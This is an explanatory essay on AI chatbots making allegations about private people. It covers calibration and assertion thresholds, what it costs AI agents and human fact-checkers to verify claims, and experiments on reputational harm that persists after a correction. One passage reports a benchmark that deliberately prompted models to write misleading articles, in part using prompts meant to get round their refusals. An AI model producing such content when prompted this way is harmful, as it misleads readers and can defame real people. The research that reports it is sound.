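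An accused person may also decide not to fight an allegation. Trying to disprove it is worthwhile only if the harm he can expect to undo, u × H, is greater than K. When u is 0.1, both are 2, so he gains nothing by trying. If u is lower, he is better off giving up and bearing the full harm of 20. Someone who never learns of the allegation also bears the full harm, but without having chosen to. Arve Hjalmar Holmen did fight, and for him K included the publicity.

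### Why the probability should stay where it is

A developer could try to get the same caution by training a model to report lower probabilities for accusations, such as 60% when the evidence supports 90%. But this would make the model miscalibrated, since nine in ten of the accusations it rated at 60% would be true.

People use the same probability to make different decisions. A parent may reasonably turn down a babysitter over a 10% chance that he has a violent past, while a newspaper should not print the accusation even at 90%. If the model lowers the 10% to 2% to protect the babysitter, the parent may hire him. The newspaper already applies a high threshold because a false story would do so much harm, so lowering the number for the same reason would count that harm twice.

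*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that gives a confidence score with its answer, and a separate rule that withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. A developer can therefore raise the threshold for accusations without changing the scores. The training reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the model can expect the highest reward only by stating its true chance of being right. The reward includes the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 90% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.09 if it says 90%, and 0.18 if it says 60%.

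Training with a single fixed penalty for wrong answers does not let a model require more confidence for an allegation than for a harmless fact. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty corresponds to one confidence threshold. One earlier method, TruthRL, sets the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one, so the threshold is 50%. A model that followed this rule and was 55% sure would name an actor's birthplace, which may be reasonable, but it would also accuse a dentist of fraud.

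A model can keep an honest estimate of the probability that an allegation is true as an internal score and abstain from making the allegation. Saying "There is a 30% chance that your neighbour hits his wife" could do the neighbour almost as much damage as a flat accusation. Arbel's experiment suggests that people discount weak accusations too little, so many readers may not treat 30% as a low number.

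### Whether models follow a threshold

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust when told how they will be scored. The researchers put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the confidence threshold in each prompt. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

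Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that 12 versions of four small open models responded to the wording of the prompt rather than to the stakes the threshold represented. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the abstention rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points instead of rising.

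To test whether the problem was that the models couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right, Moon gave them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, which responded to the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' test. Still, a developer whose chatbot often declines to discuss accusations cannot assume that it is adjusting for the harm.

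A separate program can make the comparison reliably, but it needs accurate probabilities. Moon used one set of trivia questions to adjust the models' confidence scores, then applied the adjustment to another set. At the 75% threshold, the program did worse than the simple line offering "I abstain". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out more generally that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates its chance of success accurately.

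Confidence scores may be less reliable for private people, because developers can check them only against claims whose truth they know, and most of those concern well-documented people and events. There is also a mathematical lower bound on how often models invent the kind of fact that appears only once in their training text. Claims a model makes with 95% confidence may therefore be true 95% of the time for senators but much less often for dentists. If so, a 95% threshold that protects senators would not protect dentists.

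### A million allegations at 99%

Even a perfectly calibrated model will falsely accuse many people if it makes enough allegations. If it makes a million, each with a 99% chance of being true, about 10,000 will be false.

Each of these allegations is above the 95% threshold. With L at 20 and B at 1, the false ones cause a loss of 200,000 and the true ones bring a benefit of 990,000, so making them all is a net gain under the rule. But the rule adds together the gains and losses of different people. The 10,000 people falsely accused get nothing from the 990,000 true allegations, and nobody asked them whether they would accept the risk.

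If 99% of a chatbot's allegations are true, a million of them will include about 10,000 false ones. The developer does not know which ones are false, and the accused people may not know that the allegations exist. A newspaper editor with the same error rate who prints 20 accusations a year will publish a false one about once every five years, and she can print a correction where her readers will see it.

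To bring the expected number of false allegations down to ten, the model would have to be 99.999% sure of each one. It would be very hard to show that this confidence was justified. If a checker examines a random sample of n allegations and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. She would need to check 300 allegations without finding an error to support a claim of 99% accuracy, and 300,000 to support 99.999%. For many allegations about private life, she could not establish the truth at all.

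The calculation also leaves out people who make true accusations, which lose credibility when false ones are common. That loss belongs in L too.

### Whether the stakes should affect belief

The threshold rule assumes that evidence determines how probable a claim is, and that the stakes matter only for what to do about it. Philosophers call this view purism. Its opponents defend moral encroachment, which Mitova (2023) defines in *Social group moral encroachment* as the view that the moral stakes of believing something help determine how much evidence a person needs to know it.

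*Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty* (Babic and Johnson King, 2023) surveys the main versions of moral encroachment. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder give the example of someone who sees wine stains on the sleeve of a spouse who used to be an alcoholic and concludes that the spouse is drinking again. They hold that this belief wrongs the spouse, whether or not anyone acts on it. Renée Bolinger puts more weight on the risk of error. On her view, a belief needs more evidence, or a better kind, when a mistake would be worse for the person it concerns. Sarah Moss argues that knowing something requires ruling out certain ways of being wrong, and that moral considerations can add to the possibilities that must be ruled out. For example, someone who judges a person by a statistic about a group should keep in mind that the person may be an exception.

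A purist can reply that a wine stain is equally good evidence of drinking whoever is wearing the shirt. Mentioning the stain may be cruel, but that is a reason to keep quiet about it, not to doubt that he or she drank. *An argument for moral evidentialism* (Weber, 2024) argues that people morally should believe only what their evidence suggests, because they must not assert what it does not suggest and should not believe what they must not assert. If this is right, loyalty to a spouse does not justify a kinder belief than the evidence supports.

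Basu's *Moral Encroachment And Doxastic Wronging* (2021) answers that purism is not a single thesis and that evidence alone does not settle what someone should believe. What someone should conclude from seeing a jackdaw depends partly on whether she knows what a jackdaw is and on what she wants to find out. A purist can accept much of this. A chatbot's evidence about a dentist bears on thousands of possible claims, and there can be moral reasons not to go looking for his faults. But if someone asks how likely it is that he cheated, those reasons don't change the answer.

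According to purism, the stakes should affect only whether a model reports its 84% estimate for the dentist, not the estimate itself. Many defenders of moral encroachment, including Bolinger, would also leave the estimate unchanged, because they think the stakes affect full belief and not degrees of confidence. They would object if the model treated the claim as settled, for instance by writing "he cheated his patients" or by relying on the claim when drafting a letter to his employer. A high threshold for assertion would rule out the same things, so the dispute makes little practical difference here.

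The standard for the model is stricter on Moss's view. She argues that degrees of confidence can be knowledge, and in 3:16 AM's *Saving Wittgenstein credence knowledge and semantics* she gives the example of being 40% confident that Jones smokes. Moss (2018), in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Legal Proof*, applies this to civil trials. On her account, a court must be more than 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and that confidence must also be knowledge. So "he probably cheated" could be a bad answer even if the probability were right, because the model had only statistics about dentists in general and nothing on this one. Moss may have changed her mind about encroachment, since she lists a later paper called *How to Do Without Encroachment*.

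Babic and Johnson King go further and let the stakes affect the probability itself. They hold that every way of scoring the accuracy of probabilities weighs overconfidence in a falsehood against underconfidence in a truth, so none is neutral. Someone who thinks a false accusation is especially bad may start with a lower probability that the accusation is true and raise it more slowly as evidence comes in.

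If people could check a model's accusations, this approach would show up as miscalibration, because accusations it rated 60% likely would be true more than 60% of the time. But people can seldom check accusations about private life, and when they can't, calibration tests can't show which starting probability the model should use. Nobody has a reliable count of how many dentists bill for work they never did. A record that raises a starting probability of 5% to 84% raises one of 1% to only about 50%. Someone has to choose between those starting probabilities, and Babic and Johnson King make a good case that the choice is partly moral.

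### When withholding an allegation is dangerous

A high threshold makes sense only if L is much larger than B, and sometimes it is not. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether the man she is about to move in with has ever hurt a partner. If he has, and the chatbot doesn't tell her, he may hurt her too. With L still at 20, raising B to 20 lowers the threshold to 50%, and raising it to 100 lowers it to 17%.

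A model should not state "He beat his last partner" as fact when there is only a 17% chance that it is true. At that level, it can at most give a warning that makes the uncertainty and the source clear. The benefit B should also include only what the allegation adds to the best answer the model could give without it. The model can already tell her how to search court records, which signs of danger to look for and whom to call, which is useful whether or not the man has a violent past. If the model has no record of violence, a 5% probability that the accusation is true stays at 5% after the model makes it, which is below even the 17% threshold.

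The decision is harder when there is real evidence. Babic and Johnson King describe a professor whose student tells him that a classmate sexually assaulted her. He recently learned that the accused was disciplined in 70 of 100 sexual assault cases reported at the state's colleges the previous year. One moral norm requires him to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, while another requires him to believe the student, because institutions have so often ignored such complaints. Suspending judgement wouldn't resolve the conflict, since the student would see it as a failure to believe her. If he took 70% as the probability of guilt, the threshold rule would let him state the allegation as fact only if a false accusation were less than about 2.3 times as bad as failing to make a true one, and few people could defend a ratio that precise.

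In *#BelieveWomen and the Ethics of Belief*, Bolinger eases the conflict by separating belief in a speaker from full belief in what she says. She imagines a screen that shows the temperature in Death Valley 74% of the time and a random number otherwise. A person can believe the screen by treating it as evidence, yet be only 74% confident that a reading is right. Bolinger argues that speakers are entitled to this kind of trust unless there is a specific reason to doubt them.

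A chatbot could treat the student the same way, taking her account as evidence and helping her report the assault without telling anyone else as fact that the classmate did it. It should be careful about reminding her of the presumption of innocence. Bolinger points out that the presumption concerns what to do before there is any evidence, so bringing it up after the student has spoken implies that her testimony counts for little. The risks are different if a stranger later asks the chatbot about the classmate, because a false answer could spread and the stranger may have no need to know.

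### Who sets the values

There are no agreed values for H and B. Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's guidance ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't say by how much. That ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0% and 100%.

Rough agreement would still settle many cases. If one person thinks a false allegation is 10 times as bad as a withheld true one, and another thinks it is 100 times as bad, their thresholds are 91% and 99%. They disagree only about allegations whose probability falls between those two figures. Both would reject an allegation against a private person that had a 20% chance of being true. Only someone who thought a false allegation did less than a quarter as much harm as a withheld true one would accept it. The dentist's 84% is more open to dispute, because anyone who put the ratio below about 5 would state the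 allegation as fact.

A developer that does not choose a value still ends up with one. If it tunes a model on tests that do not penalise wrong answers, L is effectively zero, and so is the threshold. Leaving the choice to users would not help much, because Kalai and colleagues observe that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and the landlord's would be only 9%. In practice the developer sets the threshold but bears little of H or K unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

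## What fact-checking research shows about the cost of checking

The assertion threshold calculation used an invented figure for K, the cost to an accused person of trying to disprove an allegation. The factor of ten in Brandolini's adage is also a guess. Researchers have measured some of the costs of checking for AI agents and professional fact-checkers, but nearly all of their work concerns public matters such as interest rates and vaccines.

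### What an AI agent spends on a check

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of writing a false article with the cost of checking it. The researchers asked seven language models to write about 60 topics from recent news, in fields such as health, finance and politics. In one task the model invented a misleading article from the topic alone, and in the other it rewrote a real news article to make it misleading. The researchers made each request in seven ways, from asking plainly to using methods from earlier studies for getting round refusals, for a total of 5,880 attempts. A finished article had 200 to 400 words, a headline, a date, a named source and contact details.

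Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model with access to web search, then checked the articles. Its instructions were to split each article into 10 to 20 claims, search for evidence, open the pages it found and copy the passages relevant to each claim. It could call a claim refuted only if it had found a passage contradicting the claim. A separate program changed any refutation without such a passage to "insufficient".

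The researchers took the cost of writing from the charges for each article. For checking, they counted 2.5 cents for every web search, including those that found nothing, and estimated the cost of the model from the length of its transcripts. The table gives the average costs per article in US cents.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
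| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 16 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| All models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12 |

The cost of checking an article hardly depends on which model wrote it, while the cost of writing one varies more than thirtyfold between models. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost therefore depends mostly on the cost of writing, and it will rise as models get cheaper unless checking gets cheaper too. Web searches make up about two-thirds of the checking cost. Without them, checking would still cost more than four times as much as writing on average.

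These averages cover only the attempts that produced a usable article, so they understate what it took to get a false article from models that often refused. Qwen3.5-Flash produced a usable article only about 3% of the time when given a plain request to invent one. This matters less for a case like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's, in which nobody was trying to get a false story out of ChatGPT and there was no refusal to overcome.

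The check was also fairly light. At 2.5 cents a search, the average bill covers only four or five searches per article, so the agent must often have used one search to check several claims. Huang and colleagues don't give an accuracy rate for the agent's verdicts. The nearest figure is for the real news articles used in the rewriting task, where the agent found about 96% of the claims supported. This shows that it could usually confirm a true claim that the press had reported, but not how often it caught a false one. In the invented articles, it rated between 10% and 53% of claims as supported, depending on how the researchers had asked for the article. Some of those claims were probably true, since a false article can contain correct background.

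An article by Grok claimed that Michelle Bowman, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had dissented from an interest-rate decision in March 2024. The agent refuted this using the official minutes, which record a unanimous vote. No such minutes exist for an argument between a husband and wife, so if someone had asked the agent whether a man struck his wife one evening in 2014, it would have run its searches and, under its rules, returned "insufficient" whether or not he had done it.

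The costs in the table are therefore for trying to check an article, whether or not the agent settles anything. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, rate how much work each article would take to verify. Models whose articles were rated as more work to verify also tended to have more claims on which the agent found insufficient evidence. The topics named no individuals, so the experiment did not measure the cost of checking accusations against private people. Disproof cost, as defined earlier, also includes convincing those who heard the allegation, which the agent did not have to do.

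### Spot checks of a long answer

Few readers check every sentence of an answer. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much a reader should trust a whole text after checking part of it and finding no mistakes. Suppose a text makes n claims and the reader checks b of them, chosen at random. An unreliable text contains two false claims, and a reliable one contains none. The chance that the unreliable text passes the check is

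q = (n − b)(n − b − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If the reader initially thought the text was equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, then after it passes, the probability that it is reliable is 1/(1 + q).

With 10 claims and 5 checks, q is 0.22 and the probability is 82%. With 80 claims and the same 5 checks, q is 0.88 and the probability is 53%, barely above the 50% the reader started with. To reach at least 80%, the reader must check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. To reach 90%, the reader must check 7 out of 10 or 53 out of 80. Adding true sentences around a lie makes a text more likely to pass a spot check, so passing is weaker evidence that the text is accurate.

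This result depends on the number of false claims staying at two. If a fifth of the claims are false whatever the length, five checks give 82% for 10 claims and still 76% for 80. The model also assumes that all claims matter equally and that the checker never makes a mistake. Bańka and Chudziak tested it on texts they assembled from public datasets of claims labelled as supported or not, using the labels in place of a checker. The results matched the formula closely, which is expected because the experiment used the same assumptions. Nobody has yet tried the model on real chatbot answers.

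The assumption of random choice fails for private people, because someone like a landlord checks what he can look up. Suppose an answer about an applicant makes ten claims. Eight are true and concern things like the applicant's employer and home town. The other two, that he hit his wife and that she left him because of it, are false. The landlord checks the eight true claims, and they all pass. If he had picked eight claims at random, a pass would have raised the probability that the answer was reliable to 98%. But none of his checks could have caught the false claims, so q is 1 and the probability is still 50%, though he will probably feel much surer than that.

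He could reject any answer containing a claim he can't verify. That would protect the applicant, but it would also rule out most true answers about private life, because there are usually no records to support those either.

The applicant can see at once which sentences are false, so he doesn't need to sample anything. His difficulty is getting the landlord to believe him.

### How long a professional check takes

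*True or False* (Micallef, Armacost and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries and identifies five steps in their work. They select a claim, then put it in context, which often means contacting whoever made it. They then consult data and experts, write up the result and try to get it to readers.

A fact-checker from Kazakhstan described how he handled a claim that a Canadian think tank had ranked Hong Kong's police the sixth most reliable in the world. He would first find out whether the think tank existed, and whether it was really a think tank or just a firm registered in Canada. If he found the study, he would check its method and how many countries it covered. He then needed about half an hour to write the article and another half hour to edit and publish it.

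Another participant, from Kyrgyzstan, said that most checks take two to three days, though the simplest take an hour and a difficult one can take a month or more. Others said they complete a couple of checks a day. Much of the delay comes from waiting for other people. A British participant said that a government press office can take a few days to explain its own statistics. At one Nigerian organisation, at least three colleagues check each report before it is published.

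These are recollections from a small group, most of whom gave interviews in 2020, when the pandemic had changed their workload. They roughly match the three days the journalist Jeff Yates spent on a fifteen-minute video, but nobody in either case timed the work.

Accusations of crime can take longer to check because the fact-checker may have to request the evidence and wait for it. For *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 people from 16 organisations, including in-house fact-checkers, who verify a publisher's own articles before they appear. One of them said she starts early on any claim that someone committed a crime, because she may have to order a document from a government agency or file a request under the US Freedom of Information Act, and she can't control when the answer arrives.

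In this arrangement the publisher pays for the check before anyone reads the accusation. The same fact-checker said it does this partly to protect itself from lawsuits. If she can't find support for a claim, the publisher can remove it, and the person it concerned never has to disprove it. When a chatbot makes an accusation without checking it, the checking is left to the accused person or a reader, who may not have an agency's address or know that the document exists.

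### Which claims fact-checkers take up

The figure of two to three days covers only claims that a fact-checker had already judged checkable. Participants in Micallef and colleagues' study said they filter out claims they cannot verify, often after a quick search. When they discover later that a claim cannot be verified, and it is important to their readers, they publish an account of what they tried and why it failed. Otherwise they file their notes and wait for new information. An average of completed checks therefore leaves out the claims that could not be verified, which include many allegations about private life.

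The editors Juneja and Mitra interviewed choose which claims to check based on the speaker's reach, how many people the claim is likely to mislead, how much attention it is getting, how much harm it could do, and whether records exist to settle it. They don't check claims that few people have seen, because a fact-check could bring them to a larger audience. One participant dismissed cases of one person's word against another's as "hearsay".

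Only the harm criterion might favour a private person, since the same participant counted loss of social standing as harm. But the chatbot's answer about Holmen would have failed the attention criterion, since it drew none until he made it public himself. A claim that he once struck his wife would have failed the records criterion as well. Fact-checkers' rules thus explain why their research contains so little about such allegations. The rules are sensible, because a fact-check headlined with an unknown man's name and the words "no evidence he beat his wife" might do him more harm than the original answer.

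Fact-checking capacity is small even for public claims. In its annual count, the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research group at Duke University in the United States, found 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Ten projects started in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. Early that year Meta, which owns Facebook, ended the programme that had paid American fact-checkers to review posts. In a survey of more than 100 fact-checking organisations, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis.

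The lab's 2025 census also gives a rough idea of how much fact-checkers publish. Many use a shared system to tag their articles, and they tagged about 38,000 in the first five months of 2025, or some 250 a day. At the average cost in the table, Grok-4.1-Fast could write that many false articles for about $50.

*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies published between 2022 and 2025 and concludes that community checking is faster and handles more posts, while people generally trust professionals more. On X, formerly Twitter, users write Community Notes that correct or add context to a post, and the platform displays a note only if contributors with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. Many notes never reach that agreement, so readers don't see them, and others appear after a post has already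 spread. One of the studies compared professional and community checking directly and found no significant difference in how much they reduced misinformation. Most of the studies concern X and more than half are American, so the comparison may not hold elsewhere.

Neither system fits an allegation that a chatbot makes in a private conversation, because there is no public post to attach a note to. If the user copied the answer into a post, contributors could add a note, but whatever their politics, they would be strangers who knew little about what happened in the man's home. Anyone who tried to find out would have to look into his life, which he might not welcome either.

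### Refuting a claim through its source

Fact-checkers can sometimes refute a claim that no document contradicts by showing that its source is unreliable. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) found that many refutations rest on this method. The fact-checker from Kazakhstan was prepared to use it on the Hong Kong ranking, which he recognized someone on Twitter might have made up. If the think tank had turned out not to exist, he could have rejected the claim without knowing anything about the quality of the police.

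This kind of refutation removes the support for a claim but does not prove the claim false. Suppose a post by someone claiming to be a neighbour has raised the probability that a man hit his wife from 5% to 84%. A fact-checker then shows that the post's author has never lived in the town or met the couple. The probability goes back to 5%. For most purposes that is all the man needs, since people did not treat him as a wife-beater before the post.

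The method requires a source to examine. Micallef and colleagues report that some fact-checkers won't take up anonymous claims because they cannot trace who made them. Others will if the claim has spread widely, and they then try to reconstruct its history from earlier copies. A Greek participant described a video that supposedly showed refugees in Greece burning Bibles. His team searched it frame by frame for recognisable landscape, contacted people in Mexico and established that members of religious sects had made it there. Fact-checkers cannot trace an answer that a model has just composed in this way, because it has no earlier copies.

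A model's invention has no source, but refuting it in this way still requires someone to show that. The user can produce the full conversation to prove that he didn't give the chatbot the story. In Holmen's case, even that was missing from the public record, because noyb released only a screenshot.

A fact-checker can ask the chatbot the same question several times. If the crime or the year changes each time, as the date did when DeepSeek-V3 was asked for a researcher's birthday, the answer is probably a guess, because details from a real source would tend to stay the same. She learns much less from a consistent story, which may come from a real source or may be a false answer that the model is far more likely to produce than any other. She may also be too late to test the version that made the allegation, since a developer can change a chatbot at any time, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in Holmen's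 case.

The developer is in the best position to check whether the model invented the allegation. It can search the training text for the man's name near any mention of the crime, and it may have logs of the conversation. Finding nothing would be strong evidence of invention, though not quite proof, because a document could misspell his name or the model could have merged him with someone else. But the developer has little reason to volunteer a result that might help the man sue.

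Checking is easier when a chatbot has searched the web and lists the pages it used, because a reader can open them and see whether any mentions the allegation. A false citation helps the accused person in the same way as a false date. If the answer cites an article in a local newspaper, the paper can search its archive and confirm that it never printed the article. But a checker can rarely confirm that a named person doesn't exist. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the invented articles tended to combine real institutions with made-up people. Depending on the model, 52% to 90% of the institutions were real, but only 5% to 36% of the named people were. If an allegation rests on the word of "a former colleague, Anna Berg", a failed search for her is weak evidence that she doesn't exist, because many real people called Anna Berg have left few traces online.

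To make scientific papers easier to examine, Ma (2026) proposes in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that researchers publish a map of their argument alongside each paper, linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Researchers would do this once, so that readers would not each have to reconstruct the links. An allegation with nothing linked to it would be easy to spot in such a map. Ma has built a prototype but has not shown that it reduces the work of checking, and a language model asked to supply links might invent those too.

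### Whether AI makes checking cheap

AI has made some fact-checking very cheap. If a fact-checker spends two full working days on a claim and her time costs $25 an hour, the check costs $400, more than 2,000 times the AI agent's average of about 18 cents. The agent's work was less thorough, but many people who could never pay $400 can afford it. Most of the fact-checkers Micallef and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI could do much of their job without them. Their doubts about judgement and context may still be fair, but agents now do much of the searching and reading that used to take up their time.

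The ratios in the table also look less alarming when both costs are small. Checking a Grok article costs 169 times as much as writing it, but still less than 22 cents. A chatbot's developer could afford to run such a check before letting the model accuse anyone, as a magazine pays an in-house fact-checker. The check would very likely have stopped the accusation against Holmen, because crimes of that kind are widely reported and a search that found nothing would have given the developer good reason to withhold the story.

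Ma doubts that better AI will close the gap by itself, for two reasons. People can keep using cheap, unreliable models however good the best ones become. And better AI writing lets one person produce many more plausible texts, while someone still has to apply even an improved checker to each text separately. Ma is discussing scientific papers and doesn't measure the effort involved, but the second reason is stronger for allegations about private people. One good fact-check of a vaccine rumour can serve millions of readers, and a British fact-checker told Micallef and colleagues that her team reuses its old work when the same vaccine claims return. A check of whether a dentist overcharged one patient is useful only to people asking about that dentist.

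The more serious limit is that a cheaper search still finds only what someone has recorded. In the earlier example, the private person's probability of misconduct was still 4.5% after a search found nothing. That figure was calculated for a perfect searcher, so a better model can't lower it. A cheap agent can, however, show that an accusation has no visible basis, which is the first step in refuting it through its source.

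An agent could go beyond existing records by writing to the accused man's neighbours and former employers at almost no cost, but this would repeat the accusation to the people whose opinion matters most to him. Records could also come to cover more of private life. Phone locations and doorbell cameras already give some innocent people an alibi they would not have had twenty years ago. But they show who was at home more often than what happened there, and a person would have to let someone record him all the time to be sure of having the right record when an accusation came.

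## Experiments on reputations after a false allegation is corrected

A man who disproves an allegation, by proving he was elsewhere or showing that a chatbot made the story up, may still not get his reputation back. A false statement can keep affecting people's judgement after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. They first found it with stories about events. Participants read, for example, that carelessly stored flammable materials had caused a warehouse fire, and later read that this was wrong. When the researchers asked why the fire had spread so quickly, many still mentioned the materials.

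The effect is well established for events, but experiments on people's reputations have produced conflicting results. Most of them compare a group that reads an accusation against a person and then a correction, a group that reads only the accusation, and a group that reads neither. If the correction works completely, people who read both will think as well of the person as people who read neither. Any gap between them is harm that the correction did not undo.

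### Politicians whose ratings stay down

Emily Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information kept shaping attitudes after it was discredited, even when the correction came immediately. In one case, the false claim was that a candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) states that the effect appeared only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed.

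Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2013), the dissertation behind the article, gives a broader account, in which some of the lasting harm is emotional. A bad claim lowers people's feelings about a candidate more than the correction raises them, largely without their noticing, and this happened across party lines. Other people accept that the claim is false but reason that its existence makes other bad claims about the candidate more likely to be true. They are more likely to reason this way when the claim fits what they already thought.

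Arve Hjalmar Holmen feared this "no smoke without fire" reasoning, which has some logic when a person made the accusation but none when a model invented it.

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found that false accusations did lasting harm even when participants had almost no party cues. Participants read short biographies of 27 invented candidates, followed by two mock social media posts about each. A third of the candidates got an accusation and its refutation, a third got an accusation and a neutral post, and the rest got two neutral posts. The researchers based the accusations, which included bribery and sexual harassment, on false ones made against real politicians. The refutations were better than most accused people can hope for, because they appeared to come from reputable news organisations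 and explained whether the false story had arisen from a misunderstanding or a deliberate fabrication.

Participants still rated candidates with refuted accusations lower than candidates nobody had accused. The effect size, d, is here the average drop in ratings divided by the standard deviation of that drop across participants. Immediately after the posts, d was 0.56 in the first experiment (437 people) and 0.50 in the second (517 people). After about half an hour it was 0.27 in both, and it was still 0.27 two days later among the 402 people who came back in the second experiment. If the drops follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of participants rated the cleared candidates lower on average, and a d of 0.27 means that about 61% did, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

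The refutations helped a great deal. Compared with ratings based on the biographies alone, the effect size (d) was about 1.3 for an accusation without a refutation and just under 0.4 for one with a refutation.

Forgetting does not seem to explain the harm that remained. When Cohen and colleagues looked separately at cases in which participants later recognised exactly which posts they had seen, the effect was still there after two days (d = 0.34). However, participants did recognise accusations better than similar neutral posts after two days, while refutations had no such advantage.

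Participants also had to choose between two candidates at a time, and they chose cleared candidates less often than candidates nobody had accused. The effect was small, with a d of 0.22 after two days. But a slight preference can settle a choice between two similar people. A landlord who has two equally good applicants and feels faintly uneasy about one will give the flat to the other.

### Accusations that left little or no trace

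In *Do False Allegations Persist?*, Ecker and Rodricks (2020) used an allegation much closer to private life. Participants read a list of a fictitious university student's actions. Most were ordinary, such as playing tennis, but one was slapping his girlfriend during an argument. When a retraction followed, participants judged his character and predicted his behaviour as if they had never read the allegation. This was true even when his name suggested a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence.

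In one possible exception, Ecker and Rodricks found tentative evidence that the retracted allegation affected how people rated a picture of the student's face. Such indirect measures may detect reactions that people do not report. According to SPSP's *Can we undo our first impressions*, experiments have often found that people still react spontaneously to a photograph in line with their first impression after they have stopped believing it. A neighbour could therefore sincerely say that he no longer believes a man hit his girlfriend, and still feel uncomfortable when they meet on the stairs.

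Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015), in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, found that exoneration fully restored credibility, though they had expected it to do so only partly. In their larger study, 358 people read about a fictional psychologist. Some read that he was accused of reporting inconclusive data and that his university's ethics committee had demanded the retraction of an article. Participants rated how much they trusted him, believed his findings and supported funding him, on a scale from −5 to +5.

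After the accusation, the group that would later read of his exoneration rated him 0.38 on average. Their average rose to 2.47 once they learned the allegations were unfounded. People who had read about the same article without any accusation rated him 2.27, so his rating had fully recovered. Those who never heard of the exoneration rated him 0.27.

Greitemeyer and Sagioglou suggest several reasons why the recovery may have been unusually easy. The accusation was vague and the exoneration was convincing. Most participants did not work in universities, so they may not have thought of reasons why a researcher would cheat, and people hold a belief more firmly once they have explained it to themselves. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers running the study hoped an innocent colleague would regain his credibility. An accusation of domestic violence would differ in at least one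 respect, since most people can easily imagine why a man might lose his temper.

### Three accusations against one man

*Did he or didn't he?* (2025) followed four experiments, published in 2024 by several of the same researchers, in which retracted accusations did no lasting harm. Participants in those experiments rated the accused man repeatedly as they read about him. The researchers wondered whether this had drawn attention to the retraction, so for the 2025 paper they asked for ratings only at the end.

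Each of the three new experiments had about 300 American participants, who read 27 statements about a man called John, supposedly from four of his acquaintances. Most were dull, but the thirteenth was an accusation, and the nineteenth retracted it. One comparison group saw no retraction, and another read something harmless instead of the accusation. All participants then rated John's likeability from 1 to 7. The table shows how far the ratings fell below those of the group that saw no accusation. The last column is calculated from the other two.

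| False statement about John | Fall without a retraction | Fall with a retraction | Share of the harm undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 | 80% |
| He kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 | 79% |
| He cut down his neighbours' beloved tree | 0.69 | None (a rise of 0.08) | All |

Only the remaining harm from the dog story was statistically significant, so Mickelberg and colleagues count one experiment with a continued influence effect and two without. But the retraction undid almost the same share of the harm in the affair story, leaving about a fifth in each case. The dog story did about twice as much damage to begin with, so its remaining harm was large enough to detect with around 100 people in each group, while the remaining harm from the affair story was too small.

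The researchers also tested whether the remaining harm in the other two experiments was small enough to ignore, but the results were inconclusive. For the tree, a remainder of one-fifth is only just consistent with the data. Pooling all three experiments gave a small remaining drop in likeability, with a margin of error that included zero. Mickelberg and colleagues say the true effect may be very small, in which case studies of this size would be expected to find it only some of the time.

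If corrections undo a roughly constant share of the harm, the most serious false accusations will leave the most harm. Someone like Holmen, falsely accused of murdering two children, would then be left with more harm than someone falsely accused of kicking a dog. But two accusations are too few to establish this pattern, and nobody in these experiments read about a murder.

### Why the results differ

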